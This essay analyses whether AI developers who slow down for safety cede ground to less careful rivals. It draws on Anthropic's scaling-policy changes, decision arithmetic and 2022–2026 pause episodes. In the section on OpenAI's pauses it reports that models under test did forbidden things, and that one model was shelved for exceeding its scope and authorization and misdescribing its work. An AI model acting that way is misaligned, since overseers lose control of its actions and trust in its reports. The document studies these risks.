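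When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down comfortably, nobody had a clear answer. Officials could get closer to one by first deciding how long and severe a slowdown they want. On nearly every estimate above, the United States could stop for three months without losing its lead, even if China kept its current pace. Two years at half speed would shrink the lead by 12 months if China kept that pace, so it would require either a larger lead or good evidence that Chinese companies would slow down as they ran out of American advances to copy.

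## Whether restraint by careful developers hands the lead to careless ones

The ceding-ground argument holds only if rivals carry on when a careful company slows down, the company loses something by slowing down, and that loss makes the most capable systems more dangerous than they would otherwise have been. Anthropic has defended its work on frontier models in roughly these terms since 2023, so most of the evidence comes from that company and its critics.

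### What a company gives up by holding back

A company that holds back can lose its technical lead, its revenue and the compute that revenue pays for, its staff, or its influence over other companies and lawmakers. It may lose one of these and keep the rest. A company that only delays a release can still use the model for research. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

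A delay like that reduces revenue first and compute later. Todd found that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about 10x a year. If a delay stopped that growth for six months, revenue would then be about 3.2 times (the square root of 10) lower than without the delay. If compute fell in proportion, Anthropic would lose 1.7 doublings of compute, or a little over five months of lead by the Institute for Progress's scaling. This is close to the worst case, because a company can keep selling its older models and investors often pay for chips before the revenue arrives.

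Restraint can drive staff away from a company or attract them. Some researchers want to train the most capable models and will go wherever they can do that. But Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice.

The effect on influence is the hardest to predict. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Legislators drew on these frameworks for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest rewrite, observes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does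 yet. A company can therefore gain influence by taking a demanding precaution, because doing so shows that others could take it too. It would presumably lose that influence if it fell so far behind that nobody cared what it did.

### How Anthropic's reasons have changed

In 2023 Anthropic said it was building frontier models mainly because safety researchers needed them. It argued that the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers would need large models to produce convincing evidence of danger. Anthropic acknowledged that such research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and said it generally did not publish its capability work because it didn't want to accelerate progress.

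A company can meet this need from just behind the frontier. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the essay, a reader reported that an Anthropic employee had told them the company wanted to stay near the front to keep its research relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid accelerating the race. Another employee later wrote that, before joining, they had never understood the strategy to rule out advancing the state of the art.

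Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive because it didn't discuss incentives. He wrote in his notes that Anthropic's founders, funders and staff would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that the company needed to explain why they would resist it. He also asked why other companies would take any notice of its safety work.

Anthropic partly answered the question about incentives in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, where it promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a dangerous level of capability before it had adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor rushing towards an imminent global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds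 without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would lose the means to study safety. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It repeated the reasoning almost word for word in a later version.

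The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
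- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it can match their precautions.

A single careless competitor close behind Anthropic is enough to release it from both commitments. The second commitment resembles the conditional plans that sustain a slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each company slows down as long as the other does. But the companies in the model can see each other's progress, while Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

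### Karnofsky's case against a unilateral pause

Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, says he never wanted scaling policies to make responsible companies slow down alone. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier, which he doesn't name, would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, they resemble the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's low-hazard example, which gain nothing from an agreement to slow down.

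Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alarm anyone. For a long time, a company may be unable either to show that its models are safe or to convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic activated stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite considerable research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a pause in such circumstances would look like a false alarm. He allows that a unilateral pause might sometimes be the best way to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

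Another of Karnofsky's reasons is the pressure the old policy created. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, the policy would have required a very costly pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the threshold, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. A promise to pause could distort a company's judgement in this way even if all its competitors had made the same promise.

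Williams and Freund came to support most of the change, since they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. But they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should do more to promote regulation that binds everyone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic may have protected its technical position but lost some of the credibility it needs if it wants other companies to follow its example.

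### The race to the top

Amodei calls his strategy for influencing other companies a "race to the top". In November, he said this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, and denied that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Some readers took the phrase to mean winning the race. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026) describes it as building the most powerful AI first so that a safety-conscious company sets the norms.

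Amodei gives recruitment as an example. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates will say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts recruits. Amodei offers no figures, and other companies have not confirmed his account.

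Amodei believes the strategy works best for the leading company but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record vindicates the strategy overall. Over nearly four years, the position Anthropic says it needs has therefore moved from near the frontier towards the lead. Safety researchers can study large models from near the frontier, but a company that wants to raise its rivals' standards has a reason to be in front.

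### A test for taking part

A company's effect on who leads and its effect on the pace can be compared directly. Let Δp be the amount by which taking part raises a careful developer's chance of building AGI first. Let r_careful and r_careless be the risk of catastrophe if a careful or a careless developer gets there first. Taking part also speeds up progress, which leaves less time for safety work and adds δ to the risk whoever leads. It then lowers the overall risk only if

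Δp × (r_careless − r_careful) > δ

If taking part raises the probability that a careful developer leads by Δp = 0.1, and the risk is 20 per cent under a careless leader and 10 per cent under a careful one, the better chance of a careful leader lowers the risk by 0.1 × 10 = 1 percentage point. Taking part is worthwhile only if the faster pace adds less risk than that.

Suppose each extra year of preparation reduces the risk by 3 points. A benefit of 1 point would then justify bringing AGI forward by up to four months. Christiano and his main critic estimated that ChatGPT's release brought it forward by between one and 16 weeks. That would add 0.06 to 0.9 points of risk, slightly less than the benefit even at the high end. But ChatGPT was only one product, and a company that takes part for years will release many.

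The same work usually affects both the pace and who leads. In a simple example, a careful company and a careless one are evenly matched, and the gap between the dates they reach AGI is equally likely to be anything up to six months in either direction. If the careful company speeds up by a month, its chance of being first rises from 50 to 58.3 per cent. The first AGI arrives only half a month sooner on average, because half the time the careless company builds it. The careless company may also speed up, because it copies the careful one or feels more pressure to compete. The table shows the effect on risk in percentage points, under the same assumptions as before.

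| Careless company speeds up by | Careful company's chance of being first | Risk avoided | Risk added | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.3% | 0.83 | 0.13 | −0.71 |
| Half a month | 54.2% | 0.42 | 0.19 | −0.23 |
| Three-quarters of a month | 52.1% | 0.21 | 0.22 | +0.01 |
| A month | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |

With these inputs, which I chose for illustration, taking part stops being worthwhile once the rival gains about three-quarters as much speed as the careful company. With other inputs too, whether taking part is worthwhile depends on how much of its extra speed the careful company can keep to itself.

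Taking part can also change each company's risk. If the careful company's example cut the careless company's risk from 20 to 18 per cent, the overall risk would fall by about a point, since the careless company is first about half the time. A Δp of 0.1 has the same effect. But if competition led the careful company to take fewer precautions, and its risk rose from 10 to 12 per cent, the overall risk would rise by about a point.

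### How much safer the careful developer is

How much a careful leader reduces the risk of losing control of advanced AI depends heavily on how hard it is to make such AI safe. In 2023 Anthropic described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. The risk is low whoever leads in the optimistic scenario, where existing methods are nearly sufficient, and high whoever leads in the pessimistic one, where safety is essentially unsolvable. A careful leader makes a large difference only in the intermediate scenario, where making AI safe is possible but takes a great deal of work. If the risks there were 30 per cent with a careless leader and 10 per cent with a careful one, a Δp of 0.1 would change the overall risk by 2 percentage points. If the risks in the pessimistic scenario were 95 and 93 per cent, the same Δp would change it by only 0.2 points.

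Soares's view is close to the pessimistic scenario, since he expects AGI built without understanding to kill everyone regardless of who builds it. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes the risks can be made so small, or of how he would discover that he was wrong. Mowshowitz considers even the best current practice, the "top" of Amodei's race, badly inadequate.

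One reader who replied to an earlier essay by Amodei put the chance of an AI takeover at around 20 per cent even if Anthropic led by three months, but thought it would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years spent well on safety. On this view, a careful company needs a long lead as well as good intentions. Armstrong and colleagues' model implies much the same, because the winner can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows.

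Karnofsky believes that incremental safety improvements reduce the risk of disaster, and disagrees with people who think only dramatically better measures would prevent it. He says that Anthropic's models resist certain kinds of misuse better than they would have without the scaling policy. But he says that nobody can be confident of making arbitrarily powerful AI low-risk in the time available, and that protecting models from the best-resourced states would be incompatible with rapid development.

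Outside checks support only part of Anthropic's case. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and didn't think it adequately supported the conclusion that Anthropic's models posed very little catastrophic risk from automated research. That conclusion may still be true, and METR agreed with Anthropic's low risk estimate for its mid-July models. But the review found a weakness in risk reporting, the practice that is meant to set a careful company apart.

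The difference in risk also depends on which rival would take the lead. The US government's test of a DeepSeek model suggests a large gap between Chinese and American models in protection against misuse. It doesn't show a similar gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, or any gap in how well developers would control a superhuman system. If the risks in the two-company model were 20 and 18 per cent, speeding up the careful company by a month would increase the overall risk if its rival also gained more than about four days.

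### When every developer thinks it is the careful one

Several companies can use this reasoning at once. In a race between only three companies, for example, each might believe that its own risk is 10 per cent and its rivals' is 20. Each expects that taking part will raise its chance of leading by 0.1, which lowers the risk by one point, and speed up progress, which adds half a point. Each therefore expects to lower the risk by half a point overall. But their chances of leading can't all rise, because they must add up to 1. If all three take part and are actually equally careful, none gains an advantage and the risk rises by 1.5 points.

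Companies have good reason to think well of themselves. Bau notes that Google began with "don't be evil" and OpenAI was founded to benefit all of humanity, but that such ideals tend to weaken under the pressure of growth and competition. He thinks idealistic companies should be held to their ideals.

Outsiders need evidence to do that. Williams and Freund said in March 2026 that Anthropic was the only frontier company publishing structured explanations of its decisions to proceed, including for models it had not released. They added that Anthropic still set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact. Embedded evaluators could make such claims easier to compare if every company let the evaluators in on similar terms. Mowshowitz reports that the companies are not yet giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

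### How rivals respond

Mowshowitz says that Anthropic, by racing to build superintelligence while also promoting safety, leads others to do both. In the two-company model, the careless rival therefore speeds up too. Nobody has measured how much of OpenAI's or Google's pace is a response to Anthropic, and both companies had reasons to race before Anthropic existed. Still, Anthropic's revenue growth in 2025 and 2026 must have put some pressure on them.

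*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* doubts that Anthropic can gain much of a lead while everyone else is racing too. Even a company with a lead might find it hard to use. In the post's hypothetical example, the leader decides to slow down while a totalitarian rival is still training its models, and has to find harmless work for all its capability researchers. Anthropic's policy has a similar weakness, because its commitment to delay lasts only as long as its lead.

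The decisions to enter a race and to stay in it need separate tests. Anthropic can't undo whatever encouragement it has already given its rivals, so only the acceleration it will cause from now on matters to whether it should stay. If it left, its rivals could also hire its staff and rent its chips. Closing the company could therefore make AI more dangerous even if founding it did too.

### Influence from second place

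Amodei accepts that a company can influence its competitors without leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic should then race to be first. Anthropic's history supports his objection. It published its scaling policy in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of Anthropic's models, and 11 companies later adopted similar policies. Those companies may also have been responding to political pressure, and adopting a framework doesn't necessarily reduce risk. Karnofsky says no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

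Competing at the front may also affect how a company uses its influence. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic has argued for narrowly targeted regulation in order to oppose bills that were already narrow, such as California's SB 1047. He also agrees with Ryan Greenblatt that Amodei's essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, plays down what is at stake. According to a comment quoted in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Soares made a similar complaint about a different piece by Amodei, which had five large subsections on benefits and democratic leadership and one line on losing control of AI.

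A commenter on *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* thought that companies trying to stay in front end up making the same decisions as people who don't care about safety. The commenter suggested steps Anthropic could take without leaving the race, including calling on governments to enforce a worldwide pause and seeking agreements with competitors. Anthropic has since moved partway toward this. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants laws that would limit the speed of AI development and prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. A law that slowed every company would remove much of the need for a careful leader.

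### Choosing an employer or a project

A researcher deciding where to work can use the same test. In the two-company model, speeding up the careful company by four hours instead of a month divides both the benefit and the harm by about 180, but doesn't change which is larger. Replaceability also shrinks both equally, to a tenth if the next candidate would do nine-tenths of the work.

The ceding-ground argument is most persuasive for a capability researcher choosing between two frontier companies. Moving from the careless company to the careful one slows the first and speeds up the second, which improves the odds of a careful leader while hardly changing when AGI arrives. The argument is weaker for someone who would otherwise work outside AI, because joining the careful company would also bring AGI closer.

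The choice of project matters too. If a researcher publishes a capability method that everyone can use, the careful company gains no advantage and the whole field speeds up, as in the bottom row of the table. Keeping the method inside the careful company is better on this test, provided rivals don't soon discover or steal it. For safety methods, publishing is better. A method that could cut either company's risk by a point would lower the overall risk by a full point if the researcher published it, but by only half a point if the careful company kept it to itself.

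Researchers also have to judge what the company will be like when it builds AGI, which may be years after they join. Anyone who chose Anthropic because of its promise to pause has seen the company withdraw it. Jacob Coxon left rather than contribute to what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, writing that "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). If the two companies are equally dangerous, which one leads makes no difference to safety, and capability work at either only shortens the time left before AGI.

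Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of Coxon. A safety researcher who shares Coxon's worries can still have a reason to stay, because making a company's models safer lowers the risk directly, whether or not the company wins the race. Someone with a principled objection, like Williams's George, may refuse to work there even if the test favours it.

### Whether both arguments can be true

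The irrelevance argument and the ceding-ground argument can't both apply to the same piece of technical work, because a contribution too small to bring AGI closer is also too small to change who builds it. People sometimes use both anyway, the first to dismiss the harm of working for a careful company and the second to claim the benefit. They could instead argue that both effects are tiny and the benefit is larger, but then they would have to estimate the two effects.

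The arguments are compatible if they apply to different actors. A company may be able to replace any one researcher within weeks, but not half its staff. One resignation would then change almost nothing, while a company's decision to stop would give its rivals a real advantage. A researcher who accepts this can't cite the company's importance as a reason to join, because on the same assumption the company would do just as well without them.

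They are also compatible if a company can replace a researcher's technical work but not their caution, as in 307th's thought experiment. In that case, worried researchers have a reason to stay only if they can affect what the company does, and the evidence that staff have changed company policy is suggestive at best.

One company's restraint may change which company leads without much effect on how fast the field advances. If chips are scarce, another developer will buy those the company passes up, and some of its customers and staff may move there too. By the same reasoning, a careful company that joins the race adds little to the pace, since it mostly takes resources that others would have used. Amodei can't rely entirely on this defence of joining, because he accepts that a leading company accelerates the field.

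## What happened when developers held back

Since 2022, AI developers have delayed a release or a training run several times and given safety as a reason. These episodes are the closest thing to a test of the claim that rivals exploit restraint, but they are a poor one because most were short, most of what outsiders know comes from the company that held back, and other events affected the same companies at the same time.

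### Unreleased chatbots in 2022

Google demonstrated LaMDA, a capable dialogue model built on the transformer, in May 2021, but let only small groups outside the company try it. Its managers worried about false and offensive answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT 18 months later, on 30 November 2022, and in December Google's managers told staff that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up. Yet Google abandoned its restraint within four months of ChatGPT's release, announcing its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opening it to the public in March.

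This episode fits the ceding-ground argument best. A smaller company introduced the public to chatbots and won the users, and Google then hurried to catch up. But safety was only one reason for Google's caution. A chatbot that answers questions directly threatened the search advertising that earned most of Google's revenue, and it cost more to run than a search engine. Google also withheld only a product. It continued its capability research throughout and is still one of the companies at the frontier.

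By its own account, Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022. It kept the model for safety research and released it in March 2023. If Anthropic had released Claude at once, and the public had reacted as it later did to ChatGPT, the race that followed ChatGPT would have started six or seven months earlier. The reaction might have been much weaker, because Anthropic was little known then. Holding Claude back delayed the race by six or seven months at most, because OpenAI's release started it regardless of what Anthropic did. Anthropic lost the chance to release first but remained at the frontier.

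### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and said governments should impose one if the companies would not agree quickly. Thousands of people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer agreed to pause. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and Musk announced an AI company, xAI, in July.

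No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in those six months, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5. This could have looked like compliance, but the companies were just between models. Outsiders can't tell a pause in training from an ordinary gap between releases unless they can see inside the company.

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because developers would have had no good use for the time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people significantly, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can now learn so much from current models about what can go wrong that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He is addressing when to slow down, not whether rivals would have joined in.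 The letter didn't test that either, because no company paused.

### Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at cyberattacks, in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Until then only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October post in which Amodei said the company had been waiting for stronger safeguards against misuse and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

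If "several months" means three to six, and a "significant chunk" is a third to a half, Anthropic gave up between one and three months. Amodei was answering a critic who doubted the company's commitment to safety, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. He was also describing a lead in released models, and Anthropic could use Mythos for its own research the whole time. A forum post, *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export*, cites informal estimates by Anthropic employees that Mythos made their research about four times faster, and Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 times.

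Any revenue Anthropic lost by holding back Mythos is hard to detect. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 145 per cent in the second quarter, when Mythos was unavailable to the public for most of the period, and 45 per cent in the third, after its release. Given third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, these growth rates imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but this growth does not suggest that Anthropic was losing customers.

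The slower third quarter might be a delayed effect of the lost lead. Mowshowitz gives other explanations in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*: users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, its Fable model had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. OpenAI had also cut prices fivefold in July, according to Yeni Şafak, and customers were moving to cheap open models.

The June release was also not purely Anthropic's decision, and without the government's involvement the company might have released the model at a different time. On 2 June an executive order asked AI companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety tests before general release. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the government's changing treatment of Mythos as part of a wider turn towards ad hoc control.

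By October, according to Anthropic, a Chinese model called GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. This was eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos and four months after its general release. The dates don't show whether GLM's developers learned from the released model or worked independently. If they learned from it, Anthropic's four-month delay before release probably slowed them down too. If they worked independently, the delay gave defenders four months to prepare but left Anthropic less time to sell an ability that nobody else offered.

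In the same post, Amodei said that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological misuse safeguards as a selling point against the company. This is the most direct claim that competitors have exploited restraint, although it comes from the company that held back. The claim concerns lost sales, and Amodei gave no figures.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all said that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment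 and security efforts* (2026) described the company's own changes over the same month. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so any harm to its position was small or slow to appear.

OpenAI paused again in late September. This time it stopped training its most capable models and stopped testing or running them with tools. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that by 17 November OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access. The pause therefore lasted at most seven and a half weeks. Bloomberg calls it brief, and OpenAI may have resumed some of the work earlier.

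OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. These are safety problems, but businesses would also avoid buying a model that exceeds its instructions and describes its work badly, so OpenAI could have made the same decision for purely commercial reasons.

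On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, two and a half to seven weeks after the shelved model was due. The company calls it "our new frontier model for your hardest projects" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's scores on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released eight days earlier.

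By subtraction, GPT-6 Astra was already 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5.2, so on this test, shelving a model had not let Anthropic overtake OpenAI. But OpenAI chose which test to report, and Fable's score leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model. After the shelving but before the new release, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available. Which company led that autumn depends on which models and tasks are compared.

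### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. WPXI reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

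Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between 12 and 23 per cent of the six-to-12-month lead he thinks American companies can have over Chinese ones. But Anthropic will not lose six full weeks of progress. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the delay. A model that starts training in January can use whatever the company has learned since November, as in the earlier calculations of overhang.

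As a second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as an experiment and a first step towards a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

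Waiting delays progress only slightly unless each new model is much better than the last. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 10 per cent faster than its predecessor did. Waiting 14 days to use it would lose them 1.4 days of progress, and waiting 60 to 90 days would lose them six to nine. A 14-day wait would lose them the full 14 days only if the model doubled their speed. Amodei proposes the longer wait mainly because it would give people more time to study a model before it helped to build another.

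Moving staff off capability work could matter more. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Suppose, using invented figures, that 150 people leave a capability staff of 1,000. Under the square-root assumption used earlier, research on methods slows by about 8 per cent. If methods account for 41 to 70 per cent of progress, the company loses about 12 to 20 days of progress a year for as long as the staff stay away from capability work. Some of them would still help Anthropic more than its rivals, since better security makes its methods harder to steal.

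Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the preceding quarter came from models less than six months old. A long pause would therefore become expensive, but a short one may cost almost nothing because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

### Doubts about the delay

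Outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, and they will not see it start in January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* centres its case against the announcement on this point, arguing that Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay, and that it alone decides when security and alignment are good enough. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Since work like reinforcement learning from human feedback can improve both safety and capability, that decision could determine how much the wait restricts.

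A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested an innocent explanation, that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and wanted its chips for the later stages of training, in which case it would have paused pretraining anyway. Another replied that a public lie on this scale would probably produce a whistleblower. Anthropic's contracts don't help settle the matter. It has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak, and owes most of that whether it uses them or not, so it has good reason to use the chips for other work during a delay.

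Anthropic had also told investors about the delay before it told the public. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, it said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, and it presented the delay as a business risk. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. In the later essay, Amodei gave security and alignment as joint reasons. Better protection against theft reduces the danger of a stolen model, but it also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so a company that cared only about profit might accept a short delay for it.

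The earlier disclosure makes the delay less newsworthy but more believable. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, which is why even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something. How long the delay was, what work continued and whether the original schedule was realistic all remain unverified.

The timing also made critics suspicious. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The second essay followed 11 days after that. Tech Trenches concedes that it can't prove anyone planned these dates. Anthropic releases models so often that almost any announcement would fall close to one, but it did keep selling new models while calling for slower progress.

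Critics have better evidence in what Anthropic told other audiences. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A draft bill that the company had promoted privately in Washington would have let a court halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The powers proposed in the November essay are much stronger. Anthropic may have changed its mind in the six weeks between the two, or it may have told each audience what that audience would most like to hear.

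Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the essay was published. This is weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little, because a large index provider added the stock that day, which obliged some funds to buy it.

### What rivals released that autumn

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news article. Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. During those weeks, OpenAI had shelved a model and paused training, and Anthropic was preparing to delay its own model. The timing alone does not establish that Google took advantage of its competitors' restraint.

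Google is unlikely to have sped up these releases because its competitors held back. Developers take months to train and test a frontier model, so Google must have started most of this work before OpenAI's September pause and before Anthropic disclosed its delay. But Google also did not hold the releases back to match its competitors. If it did respond by speeding up, the evidence would be in the size and timing of its next training runs, which outsiders can't see.

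Chinese developers kept competing on price. Yeni Şafak reports that Moonshot AI sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Citing Epoch AI, it also reports that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13 per cent in April. Most of that shift happened before the autumn pauses, so they can't have caused it. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on Vercel.

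Anthropic's delay may have set it back less because its main rival had already slowed. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its own safety problems. If both companies lost six weeks, neither gained on the other, and only Google and the developers behind them had a chance to catch up. Nobody arranged this, but the result resembles the joint pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model more than one company pausing alone.

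### Promises that rivals matched

Rivals have been quicker to match promises about openness than to match delays. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. OpenAI soon made the same commitment, and Mowshowitz welcomed both. Neither company has fully kept its commitment yet, though Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

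On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as an agreement on self-regulation with four layers of oversight, which Trump called "morally binding" but which nobody can enforce in court. Anthropic's example may have helped produce the accord, as may the summer's incidents and the July letter from AI company staff. The accord does not oblige any company to slow down.

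OpenAI went further in November, when its chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross a capability limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (bdnews24, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). Altman supported the idea. The proposal resembles the moving safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and would give companies a common point at which to stop.

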